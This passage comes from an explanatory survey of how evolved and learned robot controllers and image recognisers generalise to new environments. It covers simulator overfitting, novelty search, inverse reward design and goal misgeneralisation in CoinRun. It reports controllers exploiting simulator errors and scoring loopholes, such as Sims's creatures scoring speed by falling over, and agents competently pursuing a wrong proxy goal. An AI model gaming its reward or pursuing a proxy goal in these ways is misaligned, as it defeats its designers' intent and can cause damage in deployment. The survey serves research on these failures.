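A more flexible controller should be at greater risk of overfitting, because it has more ways to exploit errors in the simulator. In 2014, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues compared two design methods using swarms of small two-wheeled robots called e-pucks. One method, EvoStick, evolved the connection strengths of a neural network that linked the sensors directly to the wheels. The other, AutoMoDe, could only combine ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards a light, with ready-made conditions for switching between them. An optimisation algorithm chose the combination and tuned its settings. Both methods designed controllers in the same simulator for two tasks, gathering in one place and foraging.

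EvoStick did better in simulation, but AutoMoDe did better on the real robots. AutoMoDe's restrictions left it fewer controllers to choose from, including fewer that suited only the simulator. Ligot and Birattari later produced similar reversals without physical robots, by designing controllers in one version of a simulator and testing them in another. This supports the comparison with overfitting, since the second version only had to differ from the first, not be more detailed. However, AutoMoDe cannot find a behaviour that its ready-made parts cannot produce, even if the task needs it, so the result depends on how well the engineers chose the parts.

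### A circuit evolved on a real chip

Evolution on the physical device leaves no simulator to exploit. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved an electronic circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by loading a new string of bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson gave it no clock, although a signal crosses each of the chip's cells in a few nanoseconds and the tones repeat only every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds.

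Each genome was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a 10 by 10 corner of the chip. From each generation of 50 genomes, the algorithm kept the best one unchanged. It selected parents for the other 49 by rank, recombined them with a probability of 0.7 and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each offspring. To measure fitness, the computer played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and compared the circuit's average output for the two tones. The experiment took two to three weeks. The best circuit could tell the tones apart perfectly after about 4,100 generations, and Thompson analysed the best circuit from generation 5,000.

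Only 32 of the 100 cells contributed to the circuit's behaviour. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. A designer would normally rule out such effects to keep the circuit understandable, but here any effect that helped to separate the tones raised the fitness score.

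During evolution, the chip's temperature stayed within five degrees of 31.2°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. At the higher temperature, the output for the fast tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At the lower temperature, the output for the slow tone briefly jumped to 5 volts. The circuit had no time reference except the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

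When Thompson loaded the genome into a different part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also lost performance on a second chip of the same model. Because all of these losses were partial, the case is weaker evidence of brittleness than a complete failure would be.

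Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found a more severe dependence on the original hardware in a modern chip. They evolved a circuit to produce pulses at a set frequency and loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third pulsed at a completely different frequency, around 30 kilohertz. A simple oscillator they designed by hand for comparison worked on each of four chips, with frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 megahertz, a spread of about 6%. Heating the evolved circuit's original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and normal behaviour returned as the chip cooled. However, the evolved circuit was unsteady from the start, and its frequency wandered by up to 100 hertz on its original chip.

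As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing each genome on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on its performance under all of these conditions. The chips could run in parallel, so the extra tests would not slow evolution. He later built equipment to do this, which he called the Evolvatron.

### Eight rooms

Lucidarme asked how evolved robot controllers perform in rooms other than the ones they evolved in. His simulated robot had to cover as much floor as possible, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. It had eight proximity sensors and two wheels, and its controller was a network that connected each sensor and one constant input directly to both motors. A genome was therefore a list of 18 connection strengths, each between −1 and 1.

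Lucidarme used eight square rooms, three metres on a side, each with a different arrangement of walls. He divided each room into 100 squares and defined fitness as the share of squares the robot visited in 30 seconds. The trial ended early if the robot got stuck against a wall. He evolved one controller per room, with a population of 100 over 250 generations, which took about two hours. He then stopped evolution and ran each controller in the other seven rooms. The means below are calculated from his results.

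| Room where the controller evolved | Layout | Floor covered there | Mean in the other seven rooms | Lowest in the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | open | 96% | 15.6% | 1% |
| b | open | 98% | 19.7% | 2% |
| c | open | 93% | 28.9% | 13% |
| d | corridors | 100% | 42.6% | 9% |
| e | mixed | 86% | 19.1% | 4% |
| f | open | 85% | 22.9% | 8% |
| g | corridors | 77% | 53.3% | 17% |
| h | mixed | 76% | 74.1% | 44% |

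On average, the controllers covered 88.9% of the floor in the room where they evolved and 34.5% in other rooms. Most of this drop comes from the mismatch between controller and room rather than from the difficulty of the rooms, because a controller with the same 18 connections covered at least 76% of each room after evolving there.

Some controllers coped well with a new room. The controller evolved in room e covered all of room d, and the one from room b covered 94% of room a. The controller from room h, which combines open areas and corridors, did almost as well in other rooms as in its own. This may be because room h contains most of the situations found in the other rooms, so a controller had to handle them all to score well there. Because there was only one evolved controller per room, luck in the search could also explain part of the difference.

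Lucidarme's simulation encouraged specialisation. He removed the noise on the motors and started the robot from the same corner every time, so that he could compare results exactly. A controller could therefore score well by following one precise path, as with the 90-degree turner.

He next tried to evolve a single controller for all eight rooms. When he picked a room at random for each generation, the connection strengths had not settled after 1,500 generations. A controller could win in one room and have its offspring judged in another. He then tested every controller in all eight rooms and used its mean score as its fitness. The resulting controller covered 76.75% of the floor on average but only 29% of room c, where the robot got stuck in a dead end. When he used the lowest of the eight scores as fitness instead, the worst result rose to 40%, in room a, and the mean fell to 70.6%.

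Lucidarme concludes that scoring controllers by their worst room may be a first step towards more general ones, and he suspects that such a simple network cannot do well in all eight rooms. But the controller that evolved in room h alone averaged 74.4% over the eight rooms, with a minimum of 44%, beating the controller evolved with worst-room scoring on both measures, so the network can do better than that search found. Lucidarme tested the controllers evolved in all eight rooms only in those rooms, so their scores don't show how they would do in a new one.

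Pinville, Koos and colleagues note in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* that researchers in the field evaluate controllers in only one or a few environments. Most efforts to address this had dealt with robustness, meaning good performance in conditions close to those used for evaluation.

### The algorithm and the controller it produces

Lucidarme argues that people sometimes confuse the genetic algorithm with the behaviour it generates. With the same settings, the algorithm produced a good controller for each of his rooms, so it was general even though most of the controllers were not.

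In other experiments, controllers adapted to new conditions when evolution continued. Floreano and Mondada continued their evolution on the Koala, a larger robot with differently arranged sensors, and the best controllers matched the earlier fitness scores after about 30 generations. Thompson's circuit needed 100 generations to work perfectly in its new position. Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi found that controllers evolved in simulation transferred poorly to the Khepera, but a few more generations on the real robot produced reliable ones.

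A robot in everyday use can rarely continue evolving in a new environment. In a new kitchen, for example, it would need a fitness score that it could measure there and time to try many altered controllers, some worse than the one it started with. At the pace of the 1994 Khepera experiment, 30 generations of 80 controllers would take about 20 hours. Lucidarme notes that researchers usually stop evolution on real robots to avoid the bad behaviour that unlucky combinations of genes produce. The robot then keeps one fixed controller. Some researchers have instead evolved rules for learning during use, or prepared large repertoires of behaviours for the robot to choose from later.

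Sipper (2001), in *On the Origin of Environments by Means of Natural Selection*, kept a simulated Khepera robot's controller fixed and evolved the robot's environment instead. The controller only steered towards light, and the algorithm placed lamps to guide the robot around walls to a target. Each layout received a penalty score that combined distance from the target, travel time and number of lamps. When the algorithm could also move the walls, the average penalty of the best layouts fell from 806 to 351, and every solution needed only one lamp.

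### The no-free-lunch theorem

A mathematical result might seem to make poor performance in new environments inevitable. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation, which states that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. For any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

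Here *f* is a problem, meaning a rule that scores every candidate, and *d*<sub>*m*</sub> is the series of scores an algorithm gets from testing *m* different candidates. The sum covers every possible *f*, and the numbers of candidates and possible scores are finite. If one algorithm does better than another on some problems, it must do correspondingly worse on others.

If each of three candidate controllers, A, B and C, either works or fails, there are eight possible problems, from "all three fail" to "all three work". An algorithm that tests A and B finds a working controller in six of them, because both fail in only two. An algorithm that tests A and C also succeeds in six, as does one that uses the first result to choose its second test.

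Now suppose that B's design lies between those of A and C, and that similar controllers tend to behave alike. A simple way to model this is to exclude the two problems in which A and C give the same result and B gives the opposite one. Testing A and B then succeeds in four of the remaining six problems, while testing A and C succeeds in five. Knowing something about the structure of the problems therefore lets us choose a better algorithm.

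The problems robots face are highly structured. Objects fall, walls stop wheels, and a small change in a connection strength usually causes only a small change in behaviour. Genetic algorithms depend on regularities like the last one, because without them the offspring of a good controller would be no better than random controllers. The theorem's average gives every problem equal weight, and problems without any such pattern vastly outnumber those with one.

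The theorem also concerns how well an algorithm finds high-scoring candidates. A controller that has finished evolving is no longer searching, so the theorem doesn't explain why Lucidarme's controllers fell from 88.9% to 34.5% in new rooms. It does rule out the claim that one search algorithm is best for every problem. How well a controller transfers to a new room depends on which features the rooms share and on whether evolution favoured behaviour that uses them. The controller from room h, for example, clearly transferred well.

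### Neuroevolution in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call the evolution of neural networks neuroevolution. In *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) tested whether neuroevolution helps a system build on earlier skills as a task gets harder. They compared several evolutionary methods with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and ran each condition ten times in simulation. Because training continued as the task changed, the experiments measured how well the algorithms adapt rather than how well a finished controller transfers.

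In one task, a simple simulated robot had to pass seven invisible markers in a maze in order. NEAT, which starts with small networks and evolves both their connections and the connection strengths, reached five markers on average. CMA-ES, which adjusts only the connection strengths and biases of a fixed network, reached about three, and PPO stopped at the first. Giving PPO the position of the next marker didn't help. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that collects many different behaviours, explored the whole maze but earned little reward because its robot didn't pass the markers in order.

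A logic task gave a similar result and helped explain it. The network had to determine whether the number of ones among its inputs was odd or even, starting with two inputs and adding one at each level. PPO never got past the first level, but it solved the six-input version perfectly when it started there. Its network could therefore represent the solution, but PPO had difficulty moving from one level to the next. NEAT did slightly worse without the easier levels.

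NEAT lost its advantage in the maze when the researchers switched to a more complicated body, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. NEAT then reached only the first marker, although the maze was the same. Nisioti and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested could both control a complex body and transfer skills between tasks. They acknowledge that they left out reinforcement learning methods designed for transfer, and that more tuning could change some of the rankings.

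Neuroevolution is still an active research method in robotics, but the large vision-language-action models of 2025 and 2026 are trained mainly with gradients. Gradients show how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, so the computer can adjust all of the parameters together. A genetic algorithm has to find useful changes by testing altered networks. Nisioti and colleagues note that advances in gradient-based training have extended it to problems that seem too complex for neuroevolution.

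## Fixed fitness and reward functions in new environments, from 2008

Lucidarme's evolved controllers covered less floor in new rooms because they drove badly there, although floor coverage was still a sensible score. A robot can also drive well in a new environment and still fail, if its objective no longer matches what people want from it. A designer writes a fitness or reward function with certain surroundings in mind, and the function usually stays the same wherever the robot is used.

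### Novelty search

Suppose a robot's fitness depends on how close it gets to an exit. In an open room this score works well, because every step towards the exit raises it. In a maze, a dead end next to the exit can score higher than the start of the correct path. Lehman and Stanley (2008) used mazes of this kind in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* to test whether evolution does better when it ignores the objective.

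Their simulated robot had six sensors for the distance to obstacles, four for the direction of the goal, and two outputs for turning and driving. The neuroevolution algorithm NEAT produced the controllers. In the conventional version of the experiment, the fitness was

$$f = 300 - d$$

where *d* is the robot's distance from the goal after 400 time steps. A robot stuck in a dead end 40 units from the goal would score 260. One that had found the correct path but was still 150 units away would score only 150, so selection would favour the robot in the dead end.

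Novelty search replaces this fitness with a measure of how unusual a robot's behaviour is. Lehman and Stanley described the behaviour by the robot's final position alone and calculated

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here *x* is the robot's final position, and the *μ*<sub>*i*</sub> are the *k* nearest final positions of other robots, with *k* set to 15. These robots come from the current population and from an archive of earlier ones whose behaviour was new at the time. Once many robots have stopped in the same dead end, another robot that stops there has close neighbours and scores badly. A robot that stops somewhere new scores well even if it is further from the goal. The formula does not include the goal, which the computer uses only to check whether a robot has reached it.

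Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times in two mazes, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. For comparison, they also ran NEAT with random fitness scores.

| What selection favoured | Runs that solved the medium maze | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search solved the medium maze in an average of 18,274 evaluations, while selecting by the distance score took 56,334. In the hard maze, selecting by the distance score worked no better than selecting by random numbers. The evolutionary algorithm and its settings were the same in each case, so the distance score caused the failures.

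Novelty search depends on the environment too. In a later experiment in *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) removed two outer walls from the hard maze so that the robot could drive off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and search based on the distance score solved it in 2. With unlimited space outside, a robot could keep reaching new positions by leaving in a slightly different direction each time, without learning anything about the maze.

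*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) disputes the need to abandon the objective. It splits the objective into several parts and uses lexicase selection, which chooses each parent by going through the parts in random order and keeping only the best candidates on each. A robot that excels at one part can then have offspring even if its total score is poor. This method also solved deceptive problems without any explicit reward for diversity. The trouble with the hard maze may therefore have been measuring progress with a single number, rather than having an objective.

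Lehman and Stanley tested the robots in these experiments in the same maze where the robots had evolved, so the results don't directly show how a finished controller copes with a new place. They do matter for a robot that has to keep learning after it moves, because a distance score that worked well in an open hall could stop it from learning its way around an office with dead ends.

### When evolution exploits the score

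A high fitness score doesn't guarantee the behaviour the experimenter wanted. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on how fast they moved. On land, a tall creature could reach a high speed by falling over. Sims prevented this by letting each creature collapse before the test. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, then started measuring its speed.

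The 90-degree turner in Jakobi's experiments depended on an error in the simulator. Sims's falling creatures exploited a mistake in the score, which treated speed as a sign of walking or crawling. Tall objects also gain speed when they fall, in reality as well as in simulation. Sims could correct the score because he was watching the creatures. A robot that keeps learning after deployment may find a similar loophole in a building its designers have never visited.

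### Inverse reward design

Designers cannot anticipate every loophole, so Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose changing how the robot interprets its reward. In their example, an engineer builds a robot that has to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. Her reward function favours short routes and penalises grass, but it leaves out lava because she never considered that the robot might meet any. A robot that optimises this function as written may drive through lava.

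Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the function Alice wrote, which they call the proxy reward, as evidence about what she wants. She chose it to produce sensible behaviour on grass and dirt, so it is good evidence about those terrains but provides no information about lava.

To make this precise, they describe a route by a list of features *φ*, for example the number of cells of each terrain that it crosses. A list of weights *w* gives the value of each feature, and the reward for the route is the sum of the products, *w* · *φ*. Alice's written weights are *w̃*, her true wishes are *w*\*, and *M̃* is the training environment she had in mind. The assumption is that she is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true standards:

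$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi)$$

Here *φ̃* is the average list of features on the routes that the robot takes in the training environment when it follows *w̃*. A larger *β* means that Alice is better at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that her true wishes are *w*:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

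*P*(*w*) is the probability of *w* before the robot takes the proxy into account. *Z̃*(*w*) sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written, so that a candidate *w* doesn't become more probable just because it gives all proxies high values.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training environment offers a detour over 10 cells of dirt and a short cut over 4 cells of dirt and 4 of grass. Each cell of dirt carries a penalty of 1. The true penalty for a cell of grass is either 1 or 3, with equal prior probability. Alice can write one of two proxies, and she writes the one that sends the robot on the detour. Let *β* be 1.

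If the penalty for grass is 3, the detour has a reward of −10 and the short cut −16. The probability that Alice would write the detour proxy is then *e*<sup>−10</sup>/(*e*<sup>−10</sup> + *e*<sup>−16</sup>), or about 0.998. If the penalty is 1, the rewards are −10 and −8, and the probability is only about 0.12. A robot given the detour proxy should therefore assign a probability of about 0.89 to the penalty being 3.

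Suppose a cell of lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10, also with equal probability beforehand. Neither training route crosses lava, so the formula multiplies lava's value by zero in both the numerator and *Z̃*. All three values remain equally likely, even if Alice's function gives lava a value of zero.

In the new environment, the robot can reach the target by crossing either 10 cells of dirt or 4 cells of dirt and 2 of lava.

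| Value of one lava cell | Route over lava | Route over dirt |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| +10 | +16 | −10 |
| Average of the three | −4 | −10 |

A robot that uses Alice's value of zero for lava drives over it. A robot that maximises the average reward does the same, because averaging ignores the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. The lava route could score as low as −24, while the dirt route always scores −10, so the robot takes the dirt route.

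"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on simulated grid maps called Lavaland. Apart from the target, the training maps contained only dirt and grass, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor and instead received 50 numbers for each cell that depended on its terrain. The researchers fitted a reward formula to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target cells, so its values for lava were arbitrary. The robot that treated the formula as evidence and planned for the worst case drove into lava less often than one that took the formula literally. All versions did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the three known terrains, partly because it could label lava as the target.

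This caution can make the robot miss rewards. If each lava cell is really worth +10, the robot gives up a gain of 26 by taking the dirt route, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. A kitchen robot that avoided every unfamiliar object would be safe but of little use. The researchers expect robots will need to ask the designer about such cases. The method also requires a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to what the designer wants, and in their version every candidate is a simple weighted sum.

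### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Alice's reward function was wrong about lava, but a controller can also learn to pursue the wrong goal from a correct reward function. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a flawed objective like Alice's goal misspecification, and uses goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system learns the wrong general lesson from its training data.

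Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this in CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers used PPO to train a neural network that received only the screen image. A program generated a large variety of levels, so memorising a few was no help, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

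The researchers then moved the coin to random places. In these new levels, the network still steered the character past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward function was correct, since it would have given 10 points for the coin in any position. But training depends only on the rewards that a controller receives. A reward function that gave 10 points for reaching the right-hand end instead would have given the same rewards at the same moments on every training level, so PPO would have changed the network in exactly the same way. Only the network's own tendencies can favour one goal over the other, and moving right seems to be easier to learn than finding a coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for situations in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training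 but not elsewhere.

The cause is the same as in the image recogniser that identified birds by their background, but the consequences can be worse. In a new building, a robot that competently pursues the wrong goal can get much further and do more damage than one that becomes confused, which may just stop.

To tell these cases apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a controller's path, either that it is heading for some goal or that it follows a fixed rule without one. A controller shows goal misgeneralisation if the goal explains its path better but it gets little reward. They checked this in a small grid world by calculating the negative logarithm of each explanation's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation. A controller that went to the goal's old location scored 14.1 for the goal and 30 for the fixed rule. Another, which had memorised a route and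 got lost when its starting point changed, scored 72 for the goal and 69 for the fixed rule.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never specify how low a reward has to be to meet the definition. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments, so nobody could use it to diagnose a robot in a real kitchen.

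### Colours, keys and walls

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a simulated mouse learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the mouse went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training determined whether the colour or the shape mattered, and a person given the same examples might also have to ask, so it isn't clear that this was a mistake.

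A third game rewarded opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the controller still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Even in training, collecting keys did not match the reward perfectly. It was a useful step that produced more frequent successes than opening chests, which Langosco and colleagues suggest made it easier to learn.

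They also examined the CoinRun controller, which was trained with PPO. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic's prediction was highest at the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made this wall permeable, the actor went straight through it and continued to the right in all 114 cases. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so an engineer who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

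### Remedies for goal misgeneralisation

The problem in CoinRun largely disappears if training occasionally separates the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the controller to find them anywhere. This is encouraging for robotics, since a few well-chosen examples may help more than many similar ones. But the designer has to know which two things coincide in the data, and Alice could not have varied the position of lava that she hadn't thought of.

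Success rates can also hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a controller trained on 100,000 levels of the game of the same name, with the coin at the end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the controller still got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline controller. The character often runs into the coin by accident, and the paper attributes the small difference to better avoidance of monsters, lava and places where the character gets stuck. The paper also proposes ACE, a method in which the controller keeps learning on the new levels without any reward information from them.

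Another remedy is to train the controller to minimise its largest regret instead of maximising its average reward. Regret is the difference between the best reward possible in a level and the reward the controller obtains. Suppose a coin is worth 10, and a controller that always runs right misses it in the one level out of 1,000 where the coin is not at the end. Its average reward is 9.99, almost the same as the 10 of a controller that looks for coins, so training on the average does little to correct its behaviour. Its largest regret, however, is 10, compared with 0 for the controller that looks for coins.

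*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a controller that approximately maximises average reward can still pursue the wrong goal, while one that approximately minimises the largest expected regret cannot. In simulated grid worlds, training on randomly varied environments produced goal misgeneralisation. Methods that search for high-regret environments were more robust but didn't always find the best solution. As with Lucidarme's worst-room fitness, the guarantee covers only environments the designers allowed for.

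Researchers are also studying how to use human help and how to predict a controller's goal in advance. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tests whether a CoinRun controller can avoid the problem by asking an expert in unusual situations. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains controllers to find objects of a particular colour and shape, sometimes one after another, then measures which of two objects they choose in new mazes. All of these tests use games or simulated mazes, where researchers can change one feature and keep everything else the same. They show that a correct reward isn't enough, but not how often household robots fail for this reason.

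### Curiosity and empowerment

A goal written for one place can be wrong in another, so a robot might do better with drives that apply everywhere, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one that depends only on what the robot observes during its lifetime. A robot could therefore calculate this reward as soon as it enters an unfamiliar kitchen, without anyone writing a new reward function.

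*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) describes drives that reward a robot for new observations, for events it failed to predict, or for getting better at reaching a goal. These drives are meant to help the robot acquire skills before anyone needs them. It might learn how drawers open and how cups slide, then use this knowledge when a person gives it a task.

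Empowerment is a different drive, which rewards a robot for being in situations where its actions make a predictable difference:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid S = s)$$

*s* is the current state, *A* is the action and *S′* is the next state. *I* is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much can be learned about the action from the next state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in state *s*.

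In Belikov's example, a robot on a grid can move up, down, left or right. In the central cell, the four actions lead to four different cells, so the empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits. If the robot stays where it is when it hits a wall, a corner allows only three outcomes, so the empowerment there is log<sub>2</sub> 3, about 1.58 bits. At the end of a corridor, the robot can only stay or go back, so the empowerment is 1 bit.

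In practice, a network can learn to guess which action the robot took from the states before and after it. The reward is then

$$r = \log q(a \mid s, s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where *q* is the probability that the network gives to the correct action and *π* is the probability with which the controller chose it. If the robot picks its four actions at random and the network always guesses correctly, the reward is 2 bits. On an oily floor where the wheels slip unpredictably, the network can do no better than 1 in 4, and the reward drops to 0. The robot would learn to avoid the oil even though nobody had written a rule about it.

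But the same formula also rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for staying in the middle of the room. Belikov notes that an empowered agent could remain in a small area from which it can reach many different states. Baldassarre and colleagues observe that robots driven by curiosity fixate on anything interesting. A laboratory has few things to explore, so the robot will probably learn something its users need. But a home has almost unlimited possibilities, and the robot might rummage through someone's bag or break fragile objects to find out what happens.

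### Homeostatic robots

Living things keep internal variables such as temperature and energy within bounds, which biologists call homeostasis. A homeostatic robot could do the same with its battery charge. Its reward could be the amount by which an action brings the charge closer to a target. With a target of 80%, charging from 30% to 40% earns 10 points, while charging from 75% to 85% earns nothing. The formula never changes, but the behaviour it rewards depends on the robot's current charge.

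In *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, Kelkar (2021) suggests treating plans, habits and emotions as variables with target states too. A long-term goal such as a tidy kitchen could then compete with the need for power. He offers no implementation. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) argue that designers of curious robots still decide in advance that novelty is good. They propose starting from the need to stay alive instead, and adding a network with memory. They hypothesize that curiosity and an internal model of the surroundings would then develop by themselves, but they report no experiment that tests this.

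In *Need Is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Neven tested a neural network that classified pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. The results of its classifications raised or lowered its own learning rate, so accurate recognition helped it regulate its ability to learn. The researchers changed which label belonged to which kind of picture, which forced the network to unlearn old associations. This self-regulating, or homeostatic, network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

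This resembles the guest's plate that has to stay on the table, where the picture is familiar but the right response has changed. However, the network was an image classifier without a body, and it kept learning throughout the changes, so the result is evidence about adaptation rather than performance on first arriving in a new place. Because the mechanism acted through the learning rate, a simple rule that speeds up learning after a series of errors might bring a similar benefit without any need for survival.

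Horibe and Yoshida's objection to curiosity also applies to homeostasis in robots. An engineer chooses the variables and their targets, and Baldassarre and colleagues describe a built-in need for a charged battery as another form of the designer's own purpose. A robot with no other drive could satisfy that need by never leaving the charger. Animals' needs evolved over a very long time in environments where neglecting them was fatal, but nothing comparable connects a robot's battery level with the state of the kitchen table.

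Belikov proposes combining several drives and limiting the robot's resources so that it can't settle permanently into one habit. Baldassarre and colleagues would keep curiosity but direct it with a purpose stated in general terms, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. The robot would work out that this means bananas in the basket in one home and apples in the pot in another. It would not need a new reward function for each home, but its internal version of the purpose would have to match what the user meant, including in situations neither had considered.

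## Image recognisers tested on pictures gathered differently, from 2011

A robot with the right goal will still clear the wrong things from a table if it misreads the camera image. Robots process images with networks closely related to those that recognise objects in photographs, and engineers often reuse the same ones. For example, *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) studies controllers for driving that use image features from two pre-trained networks, DINO and BLIP-2, which stay unchanged while the controller learns. Mehta and colleagues credit large-scale visual pre-training with significantly improving how robots perceive complex surroundings.

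Testing an image recogniser on new photographs is much easier than testing a robot in new kitchens, so the first large measurements of distribution shift came from computer vision. A recogniser's mistakes don't affect which picture it sees next, so a fall in accuracy can't be caused by the drift seen in imitation learning, where one error leads to another. These tests don't involve movement, though, and a robot that mistakes a mug for a cup may still pick it up correctly.

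### Telling datasets apart

Researchers usually train and test a recogniser on separate parts of one collection of pictures. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) examined how much these collections differ by training a simple classifier to identify which of 12 well-known datasets a picture came from, using 1,000 pictures from each. Random guessing would be right 8% of the time. The best classifier was right 39% of the time, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training pictures.

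The datasets differed even in how they showed a single type of object. When given pictures from five datasets, cropped to show only cars, the classifier identified the correct dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 favoured side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and LabelMe's cars were often partly hidden by small objects.

Torralba and Efros then trained a car recogniser on each of six datasets and tested each one on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when a recogniser ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. The recognisers averaged 53.4% on their own datasets and 27.5% on the others. The one trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9% to 26.7%, but the one trained on PASCAL fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%. In a similar test with people instead of cars, the ImageNet recogniser did better on other datasets than on its own, because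 two of the others were easy.

Pictures without the target object also affected results. When Torralba and Efros tested car and person detectors against backgrounds from all six datasets, performance dropped by about 20% for three popular datasets. Similarly, a robot that has learned to tell plates from worktops and cupboards might mistake a round wall clock for a plate.

### A second test set for ImageNet

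ImageNet contains over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and was the main benchmark in computer vision for several years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set meant to differ from the original as little as possible. They collected photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time. Paid workers then selected the pictures that showed a given category from grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The researchers chose ten pictures per category so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test pictures.

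Every recogniser did worse on the new pictures. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential early network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. One possible reason was that researchers had tuned their networks to the original test set for years. The most recent networks should then have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones, but the opposite happened:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

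A network that scored one point higher on the old test scored, on average, 1.11 points higher on the new one, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They made two more test sets from the same candidate pictures to check how much the selection mattered.

| How the researchers chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
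|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

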